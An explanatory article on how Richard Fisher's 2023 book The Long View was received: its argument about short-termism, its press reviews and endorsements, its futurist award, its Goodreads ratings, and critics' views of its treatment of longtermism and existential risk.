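# How Richard Fisher's The Long View was received

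## The book, its reviews and its prize record

*The Long View: Why We Need to Transform How the World Sees Time* is a 2023 non-fiction book by the British journalist Richard Fisher. It is about short-termism, which means putting near gains ahead of larger, later ones, and the many ways people have found to think further ahead. It received few reviews, most of them positive, and won one award, from an association of professional futurists.

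Fisher, who studied geology, was a news and features editor at New Scientist and then a senior journalist and managing editor at the BBC. He is now a senior editor at the essay magazine Aeon and an honorary professor at University College London.

Wildfire, an imprint of the British publisher Headline, published the 352-page hardback on 30 March 2023 at £25. The exact date comes from Kiteprint (2023), which announced the book a week ahead. Headline's paperback followed in 2024, and Goodreads' *The Long View* dates the American paperback to 13 August 2024.

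The book grew out of research during a fellowship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and out of Fisher's calculation that his daughter may well live to see the next century. When the book appeared, he wrote that she would be 86 at New Year 2100. As a journalist, he kept coming across that year, nearly always in bad news about drowned cities, lost species or a one-in-six chance of human extinction. He wanted a way to think about that date without resignation.

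### The argument

Fisher uses "the long view" to mean seeing the present in the light of the past and of several possible futures. He calls people "time-blinkered" when they fall into short-termism without noticing, and "present-minded" when they deliberately attend to the present because of an emergency. Without that distinction, he would be condemning anyone who drops everything to deal with a crisis. His son was stillborn while he was writing the book, and he told Alina Ivan (2023), in *We human beings are just flashes of sunlight on a pond*, that such moments call for being present-minded. Yet in the operating theatre he and his wife also talked about happy memories and hoped for a better time.

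Part one of the book is about causes, starting with history. Medieval craftsmen worked on cathedrals they would never see finished. Later, factory workers all had to keep the same hours, and Fisher suggests that the clock may have driven the industrial revolution more than the steam engine did. *Science writer Richard Fisher’s case for taking a long-term view* (New Zealand Listener, 2023) highlights this passage.

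Fisher mainly blames quarterly reporting for short-term thinking in modern business, because it requires company leaders to report to the markets every three months. He traces the practice to the New York Stock Exchange in the 1920s. It seemed harmless at first and took decades to become the norm, but leaders who must report this way are less likely to invest in research and infrastructure. Targets do similar damage to individual workers' decisions. Fisher told Ivan that a New York taxi driver could earn far more than usual on a rainy day, but a driver with a daily target reaches it early and goes home, so cabs are scarce just when people want them. He is highly critical of free-market capitalism for encouraging such habits, but he thinks reform can fix it.

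Elections encourage short-term thinking in politicians, as quarterly reports do in executives. As the Adam Smith Institute's *Book Review* summarises the point, voters tend to replace a government if they see no benefit during its term, so governments are reluctant to adopt policies whose benefits come later. Fisher cites Jean-Claude Juncker, the former president of the European Commission, who remarked that leaders know what to do but not how to win re-election once they have done it.

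Fisher also criticises his own profession, journalism. He places public concerns on a scale from "fast fires", such as a celebrity scandal or a coming election, to "slow burns", such as inequality and climate change, and he thinks journalists and social media draw attention towards the fast fires. He once looked at the BBC News page from ten years earlier and asked himself how many of that day's stories had turned out to matter.

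Part two turns to psychology. Few other animals can recall the past and imagine possible futures as humans do, though scrub jays hide food for later and a chimpanzee in a Swedish zoo stockpiled rocks to throw at visitors. Yet most people seldom think past the next few days. Fisher attributes this partly to salience bias, the tendency to plan around whatever is most noticeable and urgent. He also draws on construal level theory, from the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, which holds that people treat time as if it were distance, so a life in the future seems abstract, like a life in a foreign country. He therefore avoids "far future" and "distant future" and prefers "deep" or "long". He also describes shifting baseline syndrome, in which each generation takes the environment it inherits as normal and so fails to see how much has been lost. People overlook improvements for the same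 reason, because they soon take them for granted.

The most striking claim in this part is that grammar may affect how people plan for the future. English speakers usually mark the future ("it will rain tomorrow"), while German speakers can say the equivalent of "tomorrow it rains". In 2013 the behavioural economist Keith Chen compared many languages and found that speakers of languages like German were more likely to save money and make healthy choices, perhaps because the future seems nearer to them. A separate study looked at an Italian city where German-speaking and Italian-speaking families live side by side in similar circumstances, and found that the German-speaking children were more willing to wait for a reward. Fisher calls this evidence tentative and allows that something other than language could explain it, which is fair because language communities also differ in culture.

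Part three surveys long views that already exist. Fisher calls a culture's or tradition's way of relating to past and future a "timeview", and he finds two in religion. Believers with a continuity timeview hand practices down through the generations, while those with a transcendental timeview look to eternity and heaven. His examples of continuity include Shinto followers in Japan, who have been rebuilding their grand shrine for over 1,300 years, and Zoroastrians, who keep their faith alive by tending a flame that must never go out. He takes from science the idea of "timefulness", the geologist Marcia Bjornerud's word for an awareness of the natural world's age, and the comfort this awareness can bring. He takes from indigenous traditions the idea that each generation owes something to the next. His examples from art include Katie Paterson's Future Library in Oslo, whose books nobody will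 read until 2114, and a poem in the streets of Utrecht that grows by one letter every Saturday.

The book discusses longtermism, the philosophical view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, partly because so many people may live in it. Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Many longtermists concentrate on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Fisher lists nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence among the dangers. He prefers the label "long-mindedness" for his own approach, which includes art, religion, family and science as well as moral philosophy. He grounds it in relationships with the living and with predecessors, whereas longtermists tend to start from the number of people yet to be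 born.

The closing chapter lists nine benefits of the long view. Fisher claims that it restores people, helps them find their way and makes the present more meaningful. He also says that anyone can adopt it, that it is democratic and that it can unite people across party lines. The other three benefits are a healthier media diet, a clearer picture of progress and a source of hope. Fisher does not say which of the traditions he has described is best.

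### The reviews

Josh Glancy reviewed the book for the Sunday Times. Neither Fisher nor Headline quotes any other national newspaper or any science magazine, and they presumably would have if there had been praise to quote. New Scientist, Fisher's former employer, had him as a guest on its podcast.

Glancy's review circulates mainly as a publisher's extract. Headline (2023) prints the word "compelling" by itself between two ellipses, so readers can't tell what Glancy found compelling or whether the cuts removed any reservations. Headline also prints one warm sentence from a review in Saga, a magazine for older readers, without naming the reviewer. Quoting either review from these extracts is in effect quoting an advertisement.

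The economist Tyler Cowen also reviewed the book, for the Times Literary Supplement (TLS). His essay, "Every Little Helps", covered three new books on long-termism and was the lead piece in the issue, according to his April 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *My TLS essay on long-termism*. Fisher quotes one favourable sentence by Cowen from the TLS, almost certainly from this essay. The passage Cowen posted on the blog is about the longtermist movement and its critics and doesn't mention Fisher, which leaves the one sentence Fisher chose as the public evidence of Cowen's opinion of the book.

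Charles Foster reviewed the book in *Stop All the Clocks*, published in the April 2023 issue of Literary Review. The magazine's website shows the opening paragraphs, which praise the book and then retell its history of time up to the discovery of the deep past in rocks. The opening is good evidence that Foster admired the book, but reviewers often keep their objections for the second half, so he may have raised some there.

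Four other pieces offer more to go on:

- The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, published an unsigned recommendation on its blog. It ends with a link for advance orders, so it dates from before publication.
- Veronika Meduna (2023), in *The good ancestor*, reviewed the book at length for the New Zealand Listener, in the issue of 27 May to 2 June. Hers is the fullest assessment from the general press.
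- Ivan's piece in The Psychologist, dated 7 June 2023, is an interview. The introduction, though, contains a short review.
- Grace Clover (2022), in *Book review*, considered Fisher alongside *The Good Ancestor* (2020), an earlier book on the same theme by the public philosopher Roman Krznaric. The review takes up four pages of the Intergenerational Justice Review, in an issue numbered 2/2022. Fisher's book is from 2023, so the issue probably came out late.

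None of these outlets is hostile to this kind of book. A journal of intergenerational justice is likely to welcome a book about future generations, and magazines usually interview authors whose books they already consider worth their readers' time. The people least likely to enjoy *The Long View* therefore mostly did not review it, though this does not make the praise insincere.

Bloomberg's coverage is a borderline case between a review and an interview. Akshat Rathi, who covers climate for Bloomberg, links on Goodreads to what he calls his "climate review" of the book, but Fisher lists a Bloomberg piece with Rathi under interviews. Goodreads also has the main record of ordinary readers' opinions, with 165 ratings and 22 written reviews.

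### Endorsements

The publisher, Headline, prints fourteen quotations without names under the heading "Reviews", which makes it easy to confuse endorsements with independent reviews. An endorsement is praise from another author that a publisher prints to promote a book. The bookshop Fishpond prints the same fourteen quotations with names, and eleven of them are endorsements. Only the extracts from the Sunday Times, Saga and Literary Review come from the press.

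The best-known endorser is the novelist Ian McEwan. Most of the others write on related subjects. They include Bjornerud, whose "timefulness" Fisher discusses in the book; Thomas Moynihan, who wrote *X-Risk*, a history of how people came to grasp that humanity could die out; Vincent Ialenti, who wrote *Deep Time Reckoning*; and the psychologist Thomas Suddendorf, who co-wrote *The Invention of Tomorrow*.

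These endorsements are weak evidence of how the book was received. Publishers print only the praise, so a mediocre book's endorsements would look much like a good one's. Two of the endorsers also had professional connections to Fisher. David Robson, who called it "a landmark book", has been an editor at New Scientist and BBC Future, according to Penguin Random House's *David Robson*, and Fisher worked for both. Rowan Hooper interviewed Fisher for the New Scientist podcast. Such connections are not improper, as British science writing is a small field.

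Even the wording of the endorsements varies. Headline's page quotes the popular science author Lewis Dartnell as saying "cannot recommend enough", while Fisher's page quotes him as calling the book "utterly brilliant". Dartnell's credit, which advertises one of his own books, has also changed from *The Knowledge* to *Being Human*. The list still shows that several people who know the subject well were willing to endorse Fisher's treatment of it.

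### Prizes

The book's one clear win came from the Association of Professional Futurists (APF), a body for people who work in strategic foresight. APF's *IF Awards Winners 2023* lists *The Long View* as one of 14 winners from 106 submissions, with a further 13 honourable mentions. The other winners include a card game, a trend report for town planners, an art project about humans gestating endangered sharks, and a scheme to give houseplants their own money. The award suggests that the book has standing among futurists, who are a natural audience for it, but the competition was not a literary one, so the win is little evidence of how well the book is written.

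*The Long View* also made the longlist of the 2023 Inc. Non-Obvious Book Awards, an American prize for business and other non-fiction. Non-Obvious (2023) chose 100 titles from more than 1,000 published between November 2022 and October 2023. The list is alphabetical, so Fisher's place at number 73 is not a ranking. The award's founder, Rohit Bhargava, already admired the book, having made it a Non-Obvious "Book of the Week" and had Fisher on his podcast.

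It is unclear whether the book got past the longlist. Fisher describes it as "shortlisted". The organisers did cut the 100 longlisted books to a shortlist of ten and five winners that December, but the announcement reposted as GHWCC's *Here Are the 15 Best Business Books of 2023* (2023) names none of the fifteen. Authors sometimes write "shortlisted" when they mean "longlisted", and the award's own list confirms only the longlisting.

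Literary Hub's *Here’s the longlist for the 2023 Baillie Gifford Prize for Nonfiction* (2023) lists all 13 books longlisted for Britain's leading non-fiction award, and Fisher's is not among them. Fisher claims no science-book prize either, and the only other distinction he lists is a cartoon in the satirical magazine Private Eye.

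## Judgements of its breadth, hopefulness and practical use

The reviewers who praised the book mostly did so because Fisher writes well and cheered them up. Foster called the book "an antidote to despair" in the opening paragraphs that Literary Review shows to non-subscribers. A few weeks later Meduna called it "a welcome antidote to doomism".

Foster's version is the more alarmed of the two. He begins by calling the book "a war book" because he sees a struggle over how people view time, and thinks human survival may depend on it. He finds it so obvious that governments and companies are dangerously short-termist that his only evidence is to tell readers to open a newspaper. He takes comfort in the possibility of a shift to longer-term thinking, which he considers vital. The extract on the website of Headline, the publisher, omits the talk of war but keeps the antidote, which makes the book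 seem gentler than Foster described it.

Meduna, whose full review is on the NZ Herald website, recommends a longer perspective mainly because it would help people deal with climate change and ecological collapse together and fairly. She calls a more optimistic outlook an "added benefit" that readers might gain. She thinks they could use it, because short-term living leaves people anxious and helpless, and some ashamed of what they will hand down.

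Fisher's hope is fairly modest. In an article for the Intergenerational Foundation, a British charity that speaks up for younger and future generations, he describes the future as a place of "branching possibilities" where people still have choices, but he does not predict that things will turn out well. Meduna picks up the same idea. It is easier to defend than optimism because it requires only that the outcome is still open, though some of the possibilities are terrible. Fisher also has a more ordinary reason to be cheerful, because good news tends to be slow. He told Ivan that the fall in global poverty over recent decades has been a great success, and that the press barely covers such trends because they happen so gradually.

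In the one sentence that Headline reprints, the reviewer for Saga magazine also calls the book "uplifting and hopeful" and recommends the long view more as a route to a fuller life than as a duty. Ivan says something similar from experience, that feeling connected to something larger can bring purpose and energy after a loss. This is a different benefit from Foster's, because a book could console its readers without improving humanity's chances. The reviews that call the book uplifting do not always make clear which benefit they mean.

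Meduna praises the storytelling most. She calls Fisher "an exceptional storyteller" and says that his stories sustain the whole book. They range from the Bronze Age people who cut the White Horse of Uffington into an English hillside to long-dead company bosses who put their workers' welfare before profit. She found that just reading about people who lived by the seasons slowed her heart rate, and that the invention of clocks came to seem almost a mistake. She also likes that Fisher doesn't preach. He shows people already practising long-term thinking in religion, science and art, which gives the impression that it is a normal human activity some societies have neglected. That is a good way to persuade people, though the examples prove only that some groups have managed to think long-term, often with a shrine or a church to organise them.

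Ivan admired the book's mix of cultures and disciplines and the sense of wonder that came with it. One example is Siccar Point on the Scottish coast, where rocks formed 60 million years apart sit side by side. Fisher calls such places "temporal windows" because they let people see deep time directly.

In the extract from his Sunday Times review that Headline and Fisher both quote, Josh Glancy calls the book "an erudite survey" and hopes that "our political class reads and absorbs" it. He says Fisher believes the subject could decide humanity's fate, but doesn't explicitly agree. The book is also a slightly odd one to recommend to politicians, because it has no list of things for them to do.

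### Too much in one book?

Clover, in the Intergenerational Justice Review, says the book reads like "a beautiful patchwork quilt", and that this is "for better and for worse". Fisher takes the reader from religious practice in Japan to small-town businesses in America, and often introduces research with an anecdote about the scholar who did it. Clover enjoyed this and found the overall structure satisfying, but she worries that there is so much detail that readers may start to skim. Fisher also brings in terms from psychology and economics and moves on quickly, so readers who don't know those fields may wonder why the terms are there.

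Clover also says that the detailed treatment of psychology sets the book apart from others on similar themes. The two judgements are compatible, though slightly in tension, because a reader can follow the general account of why the future feels remote and still lose track of which named effect is which. Construal level theory, shifting baseline syndrome and salience bias are a lot to take in if the book gives each its own anecdote and then moves on to the next.

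Other readers liked what worried Clover. On Shepherd, a website where authors recommend books, one contributor says the best parts are the anecdotes in which Fisher wanders "off piste". Another concedes that the range of topics is huge but thinks the analysis stays clear-headed. Both chose the book as a favourite, so they were unlikely to criticise it, but their comments do suggest that the digressions are a matter of taste. They will distract readers who want an argument, but probably not those who enjoy a leisurely exploration of the subject.

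### The missing programme

Clover also points out that Fisher offers no concrete policies, either for individuals or for governments, to deal with the largest risks. Her comparison with Krznaric's *The Good Ancestor* makes the gap obvious, because the two books share a theme and many examples. Krznaric wants a "deep democracy", and has four proposals for getting there:

- "Guardians of the future" would represent young and unborn people in government. Wales already has a commissioner who checks policies against sustainability criteria.
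- Citizens' assemblies, which would draw members by lot from everyone aged 12 and over, would support the guardians and keep them in check. They would have some power to enforce their decisions.
- Future generations would have rights in international law, which would also make "ecocide", the extensive destruction of the natural world, a crime.
- Self-governing cities would go further than national governments are willing to.

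His economic programme includes a tax on shares that depends on how long the owner has held them, more local and circular production, and democratic ownership of renewable energy, so that a small rich group can't shelter from climate change while everyone else suffers it. The share tax is aimed at investors' impatience, which is one of Fisher's main complaints when he writes about quarterly reporting.

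Two reviewers nevertheless thought that Fisher did provide solutions. Ivan calls them "creative", and the Adam Smith Institute calls them "thorough and thought-provoking". Ivan's example is a richer vocabulary for talking about the future, and the institute's is "perspective thinking", which means imagining life from the point of view of someone in the future. These mental exercises may well help, but they are not what Clover was looking for, so the reviewers disagree partly about what counts as a solution.

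It would be unfair to mark the book down for its lack of policy, because its subject is how people see time. Clover herself says that Fisher had two aims, to understand how short-termism took hold and to suggest how people might acquire a deeper sense of time, and that he was "highly successful" in achieving them. Fisher's own account of what he wanted to understand matches hers. In his article for the Intergenerational Foundation, he lists the roots of short-termism, the history and psychology of how people think about time, and the ethics of the long term, but not legislation.

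This defence doesn't completely work, because in part one Fisher blames institutions such as quarterly reports, daily targets and elections. If he is right, a manager who has learned to feel the age of the rocks still has to report to the markets in three months. The taxi driver who goes home early in the rain would need only a weekly target, not a new relationship with deep time. For problems like these, rules seem to matter more than outlook. Fisher's subtitle also promises to transform how the *world* sees time, which is a lot to ask of individual readers.

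Elections are a better case for Fisher because the pressure there comes from voters. Any reform needs voters who are willing to wait, and a popular book might conceivably persuade a few. Even here, reform can come before public attitudes change. Wales created its Future Generations Commissioner, presumably without first persuading the public to take the long view. The fairest verdict is probably that Fisher's choice of subject is legitimate but leaves the institutional half of his diagnosis without a matching remedy.

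Fisher does have views on policy. At the Guernsey Literary Festival in May 2024, according to the Bailiwick Express, he called on businesses and governments to give up short-termism, cited the Welsh commissioner with approval, and mentioned companies that offer investors a 300-year vision. He also gave everyday advice of the kind some readers missed in the book, such as adding long-term data and trends to one's daily news. FUTURES Podcast's *The Long View w/ Richard Fisher* (2023) lists a segment of about twelve minutes on the role of policy, compared with less than nine on religion. Fisher's willingness to discuss policy with interviewers and audiences suggests that he put the book's emphasis elsewhere on purpose.

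A programme for action would not have made *The Long View* less hopeful. Krznaric's *The Good Ancestor*, which offers one, is "surprisingly uplifting" according to a review on BJGP Life, the blog of a British medical journal for family doctors. The review also says that Krznaric is hopeful without being naive.

Clover finds Krznaric repetitive in places, noting that he asks three times whether authoritarian governments are better at planning ahead. She also thinks he sometimes mentions art projects for the sake of it, whereas Fisher considers what they mean. But she recommends reading the two books together rather than choosing between them. She thinks individuals can adopt the long view, and that this can be the basis for a second phase in which politics and the economy change as well. This is sensible, but it assumes that people who feel better about the future will go on to the second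 phase, and some may not.

### Political uses

The reviews are a small test of Fisher's claim that the long view can unite people across party lines, since his admirers include both a free-market think tank and a critic of free markets.

The Adam Smith Institute's unsigned reviewer strongly recommends the book and repeats Fisher's complaints about capitalism without disputing them, but is more interested in planning law. The reviewer argues that a shortage of laboratory space around Oxford and Cambridge holds back the life sciences and deprives future generations of the benefits. The reviewer would allow building on parts of the green belt, the land around English cities where planning rules restrict development, or relax the rules that protect Grade II listed buildings so that scientists could use them. Politicians won't do this because it would lose them votes, which the reviewer gives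 as a clear example of the short-termism Fisher describes.

It is a reasonable use of the argument, but someone on the other side could use the book just as easily. Earlier generations left protected countryside and old buildings to this one, and Fisher strongly favours that kind of inheritance. Opponents of the new laboratories could also cite his shifting baseline syndrome, in which each generation loses a few more fields and soon forgets they were there. Clover says ecological collapse is the book's main theme, while the Adam Smith Institute mentions climate change once, as an example of a problem that feels distant.

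Clover favours wider economic change. She notes that Fisher's hopes for reform rest on practices such as "conscious" and "inclusive" capitalism. Krznaric, by contrast, sees a basic conflict between endless growth and a liveable planet, and wants to replace the present system. Clover doesn't criticise Fisher for being milder, but her conclusion calls for a transformation of culture, politics and the economy that the Adam Smith Institute would be very unlikely to support.

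The two reviewers agree that society is too short-termist but would disagree about nearly every remedy. Fisher's claim gains some support from both camps accepting the diagnosis, but their agreement seems to depend on his not offering a programme. Had he endorsed Krznaric's share tax, or building on the green belt, he would probably have lost one of the reviewers.

Ordinary readers didn't always find the book unifying either. One Goodreads reviewer wrote in July 2024 that it helped explain what is wrong with conservatives, who supposedly live in an eternal present, and praised a slogan from Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. Another reader took Fisher to be showing that capitalism and long-term thinking are incompatible, though Fisher doesn't go that far. A third found nothing new in the book for anyone who already thinks badly of late capitalism.

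### Ratings on Goodreads

As the Goodreads page stood in June 2026, 165 people had rated the book:

| Rating | Readers |
|---|---|
| Five stars | 48 |
| Four stars | 74 |
| Three stars | 32 |
| Two stars | 10 |
| One star | 1 |

122 readers, or 74%, gave the book four or five stars, and the average rating was just under four. Four stars was by far the most common rating, which fits the written reviews, where many readers liked the book but had one reservation.

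The usual reservation is that the book is uneven. One reader found the sections on capitalism and politics dry, while another, writing in Chinese, would have given five stars if the second half had been less disorganised. Others say that some chapters are better than others, or that the book is slow at times, though one of them wonders whether that is the point. Since these readers don't agree on which parts are weak, the cause may be the breadth that Clover described. Most people will find a chapter that doesn't interest them in a book that covers business, grammar, geology and art. The same variety pleased a reader who thought there was "something for every nerd".

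Two reviewers wanted more practical advice, and one of them asked specifically for everyday actions. This gap is in some ways harder to excuse than the one Clover pointed out. A writer whose subject is how people think can reasonably decline to draft laws, but advice on how to think differently is part of that subject. Fisher does offer some, for instance on choice of words and on news, but evidently not enough for these reviewers.

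Two reviewers also complained that the outlook is too Western. The complaint applies more to the history in part one, which uses medieval cathedrals, life insurance in Amsterdam and the New York Stock Exchange to explain how the West became short-termist. Clover credits Fisher with many examples from outside the West, but they mostly come later, as alternatives. They include the Shinto shrine, the Zoroastrian flame and the indigenous traditions. One of the two reviewers also objected to the space given to longtermism.

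The harshest detailed review came in January 2025 from a reader who liked the premise but thought the research looked like the results of a lot of searching online. This reader accused Fisher of hindsight bias, and of assuming that when one thing follows another, the first must have caused the second. The review gives no examples, but the suggestion that the clock did more than the steam engine to drive the industrial revolution is open to that charge. The reader also wanted Fisher to say what he thinks instead of leaving people with something to ponder. Fisher refuses to rank the traditions he describes, which some readers will see as open-minded but this one clearly found evasive.

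Most people who mentioned the book's tone found it hopeful. They called the book "gently uplifting" or "actually quite hopeful", and one thought the long view could be healing. But a reader in July 2023 who enjoyed the book sometimes felt they were "drowning" in the impossibility of civilisation surviving climate change, then conceded that there might be time after all.

These readers chose to read a book about long-term thinking, so they were probably fond of the idea already. One bought a copy after hearing Fisher speak at the Edinburgh International Book Festival, and another is Rathi, the Bloomberg journalist who has interviewed him. People who gave up after a chapter may not have rated it. The complaints also come from very few people, because there are only 22 written reviews and about 140 people gave a rating without explaining it.

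## Judgements of its treatment of longtermism and existential risk

Reviewers disagree about whether longtermism is the book's subject, one of its many examples or something Fisher warns against, and they differ partly over what the word means. One Goodreads reader thought Fisher "focussed way too much" on longtermism, which the reader called a recent Western invention. Yet in *To make the present feel more meaningful, think beyond it* (2023), an article for the American news site Vox, Fisher says he learned from writing the book that he is "not a longtermist".

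### The argument Fisher reports

According to Clover, the book sets out the case for longtermism as philosophers such as William MacAskill make it. MacAskill starts from the idea that future people are people and that harm is equally bad whenever it happens, so it makes no moral difference whether a child cuts herself next week or in a hundred years. People who don't exist yet can't vote, lobby or march, so politicians have little reason to think about them.

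In Vox, Fisher reduces the argument for longtermism to three premises: future people matter, there could be a lot of them, and people today can make their lives better or worse. The conclusion in the weaker version of longtermism is that improving the long-term future is *a* key moral priority, while in the stronger version it is *the* key priority.

Much of the argument's force comes from the number of people who could live in the future. Fisher gives a figure of over 100 trillion, or more than 12,500 for each of the 8 billion people alive now. If the figure is right, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save over 100 million future lives on average. Someone who relied only on this calculation could justify ignoring a great deal of present suffering.

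Fisher reports that critics fear this sort of "mathematical blackmail", and that a fanatic might do real harm to remove a tiny danger in the deep future. Effective altruists describe following an argument that far as taking the train to "crazy town". He says longtermists reply that the weaker version of their view asks much less of people, and that those alive now would be the first to suffer if the world ended. This is a good reply for extinction, because the same one-in-a-million cut saves 8,000 lives on average even if only the present population counts. But it does not justify projects whose benefits would all come thousands of years from now.

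### Long-mindedness

Fisher starts from family instead. His daughter's children could live to 2150, and a generation or two later his descendants might be alive when the 23rd century begins. This led him to the 18th-century politician Edmund Burke, who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn, a line Ivan uses to open her interview. On this view, people owe something to later generations because earlier ones left something to them. Fisher prefers it to what he calls the "god-like" approach of adding up everyone's well-being across time.

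Fisher finds similar ideas outside Europe. People usually take the Iroquois Seventh Generation principle to mean planning for the next seven generations, but some Native American scholars count from great-grandfather to great-grandchild, which puts the living in the middle. Cecil Abungu, a researcher who has been collecting examples of long-term thinking in Africa, told Fisher about the Meru people of Kenya. Young Meru men used to raid a neighbouring community's cattle every year, but they left some behind so that the next generation could win the same status by raiding.

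The Meru case is unusual among Fisher's examples because the raiders gave something up. The people he met at the Future Library in Oslo didn't see the project as a sacrifice, although almost none of the adults there will live to read the books. Fisher concludes that long-mindedness "needn't involve making a choice" between caring about the near term and the long term.

Fisher's treatment of longtermism seems too easy. A health ministry that stockpiles vaccines against a pandemic that may never come has less to spend on this winter's patients, and feeling connected to one's great-grandchildren doesn't settle how much less it should spend on them. Longtermists at least have a method for answering that question, though it is sometimes alarming. Fisher offers "temporal virtues" such as temperance and humility, and leaves it to others to work out how they fit with longtermism.

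Fisher's one definite aim is to leave later generations able to choose for themselves. He argues that nobody today can predict their values, just as nobody a century ago could have imagined today's. Because extinction would end all choice, he comes close to the longtermists' position on the risks that worry them most, without needing their calculations.

MacAskill treats the neglect of the future largely as unfairness to people who have no vote, whereas Fisher is more interested in how the mind handles time. *Why we're trapped in short-term thinking and how to take the long view* (Fisher, 2023), an article for New Scientist, begins with Kent Cochrane, who suffered a brain injury in a motorcycle crash in 1981. When a psychologist asked Cochrane what he would be doing the next day, he didn't know.

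### Is longtermism the book's subject?

In her review on the NZ Herald website, Meduna says the book's focus is "the growing philosophical movement of longtermism", and that Fisher arranged it to ease readers into the movement's ideas. She adds that he is well aware of the controversy over its more technological side and prefers "cathedral thinking", or working on projects that will outlast their makers.

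But Meduna also says that people already practise longtermism in religion, indigenous cultures and the arts. The Shinto followers who rebuild their shrine are not longtermists in MacAskill's sense, since their reason has nothing to do with how many people are yet to be born. She seems to use the word for long-term thinking in general. Foster does the same when he says Fisher thinks "a shift to long-termism" is vital and possible; he means only the opposite of short-termism. Podbean's *Longtermism and Our Future*, a podcast interview with Fisher, also applies the word to a conversation about capitalism, the evolution of foresight and deep time.

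*Longtermism*, a guide from the effective altruism careers charity 80,000 Hours, warns that people often mistake longtermism for the idea that society should do more long-term planning. The charity thinks longtermism's main implication is that extinction risks need urgent work.

Fisher is partly to blame for the confusion over the label "long-termist". His newsletter, now called The Long View: A Field Guide, used to be The Long-termist's Field Guide. The Long Now Foundation's *the vocabulary of long term thinking* describes a glossary in the newsletter that listed "Longtermism (Oxford style)" as only one of several meanings of "long". In Resilience's *A lexicon of time* (2023), the futurist Andrew Curry explains that Fisher used to say "long-termist" for what he now calls "long-minded", but effective altruists had since taken over the word. A reviewer who knew Fisher's earlier work could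 reasonably have kept using his old label.

Clover uses "longtermism" only in its philosophical sense and reaches a different conclusion from Meduna. She treats it as just one of the long views in part three. She thinks Fisher is most drawn to a view rooted in nature and in what one generation hands to the next, though he also sees merit in many longtermist principles.

Her reading fits Fisher's own statements best. In Vox he calls longtermism "a modern variant" of a much older duty to posterity. In his article for the Intergenerational Foundation, he says that the longtermists' approach "promises a novel way of seeing our ethical priorities" but is not the only way to think long-term. The Adam Smith Institute reviewer summarised the book without mentioning longtermism, which would be strange if it were the main subject. The Goodreads complaint is harder to assess, because a reader who dislikes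 longtermism may find even a short treatment too long.

### How far ahead to look

Clover notes that Fisher never says how far ahead people should look. Krznaric sets a minimum of 100 years in *The Good Ancestor*. The philosopher Hilary Greaves and MacAskill consider thousands or even billions of years, and Clover says that, compared with them, Krznaric almost seems to care only about the present.

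Fisher differs from the strong longtermists more than this comparison suggests. Dylan Matthews, in *The case for caring about the year 3000*, quotes Greaves and MacAskill as saying that people judging an action can often begin by ignoring its effects in "the first 100 (or even 1,000) years". They again argue from the size of the future population, which they expect to be at least a quadrillion even if there is only a one per cent chance that humanity lasts as long as the Earth stays habitable. Fisher's reason for thinking about the future is his daughter's life, but even if she lives to see 2100, all of it will fall within the period that Greaves and MacAskill would often ignore at first.

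The lack of a set time horizon suits a book about perspective, which looks back as much as forward. In a passage on Big Think, an American ideas website, Fisher also says that deep time may stay "daunting and intractable for many" for the foreseeable future, though people have learned to live with other abstractions, such as law and charity. But without a time horizon, a reader can't tell whether a 30-year plan for the railways counts as taking the long view, or how much the year 5000 should matter.

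### Effective altruists and their critics

Fisher's Vox article came out when effective altruism was in trouble, and he mentions its financial, racial and sexual scandals as well as the argument over longtermism itself. On 29 March 2023, the day before the book's publication, a member of the movement's main online forum recommended the article as a "more pluralist version of longtermism". The member was tired of press coverage that dwelt on the extremes the philosophy might lead to, and was glad to see someone explain how it could appeal widely. The post had a score of 22 from other members' votes and no comments. The member was looking forward to the book but hadn't read it, so the post isn't a review of it.

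Two weeks later Curry, who works at the School of International Futures in London, read the same article as an attack on effective altruists. Curry's copy of the book had only just arrived. Curry wrote that Fisher was "taking the effective altruists to task" for believing that people can't help future generations while helping present ones. Few effective altruists would say they believe this, and Fisher himself reports their reply that much of their work helps both.

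The article's criticism is gentler than Curry implies. Fisher attributes the harshest objections to unnamed critics and leaves others to decide whether his approach is compatible with longtermism. He also quotes with approval Leopold Aschenbrenner, who co-wrote parts of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and suggested a "Burkean longtermism" that would pay more attention to the ties between generations. The forum member therefore came closer to the article's tone, but was wrong to call long-mindedness a kind of longtermism, since Fisher thinks long-mindedness is the broader category.

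Fisher also discloses in the article that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes, made two grants in support of the book. The money went directly to his research assistant and his international publicist. The grants are relevant to how independent he was of the movement, but neither Meduna nor Clover mentions them. They are no reason to think he softened his criticism, and he rejects the longtermist label in the same article.

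Rathi, the Bloomberg climate journalist, liked the criticism. In an April 2024 Goodreads note, he wrote that the book "helpfully points to the problems of the Effective Altruism crowd", but didn't say what those problems are.

A passage Rathi quotes from his Bloomberg article suggests one objection, that people have always been bad at forecasting and get worse the further ahead they look. This is a serious problem for the stronger version of longtermism, because the effects that matter most on that view are also the hardest to predict. A longtermist could answer that nobody needs a detailed forecast to know that extinction would be bad.

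Recommending the book elsewhere, Rathi picks out Fisher's claim that people have "never before had such leverage to shape the trajectory of the future". Longtermists would like this claim too, and MacAskill could have written it. It is slightly awkward next to the point about forecasting, since leverage is of limited use to people who can't foresee its effects. The two points fit together best if the leverage is mostly a power to do damage, which would again make avoiding irreversible harm the sensible priority.

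Cowen explains the hostility to longtermism differently. In the passage from his TLS essay posted on Marginal Revolution, he says that its advocates rely on analysis and neglect empathy, though the real disagreements come from emotion and temperament. His conservative and libertarian friends suspect a plan for more state power, or even world government, for the sake of benefits that will probably never arrive. They also suspect that longtermists care about short-term politics as much as everyone else does.

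If Cowen is right, Fisher's approach through children and ancestors might persuade people unmoved by the arithmetic. It probably wouldn't reassure the libertarians, who worry about what governments would do with the idea. It also doesn't seem to have fully persuaded Cowen. The sentence Fisher quotes from the TLS calls the book "sprawling in its coverage, but clear throughout" and its vision compelling. But the podcast listing in Metacast's *Every Little Helps* (2023) describes Cowen's essay as about "the advantages of gradual reform over long-term thinking". The other books he was reviewing included Greg Berman and Aubrey Fox's *Gradual*.

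### Existential risk

Clover gives existential risk the most attention. She separates AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war from slower problems such as child poverty and the failure to invest in preventive healthcare, though she thinks ecological collapse matters most to both Fisher and Krznaric.

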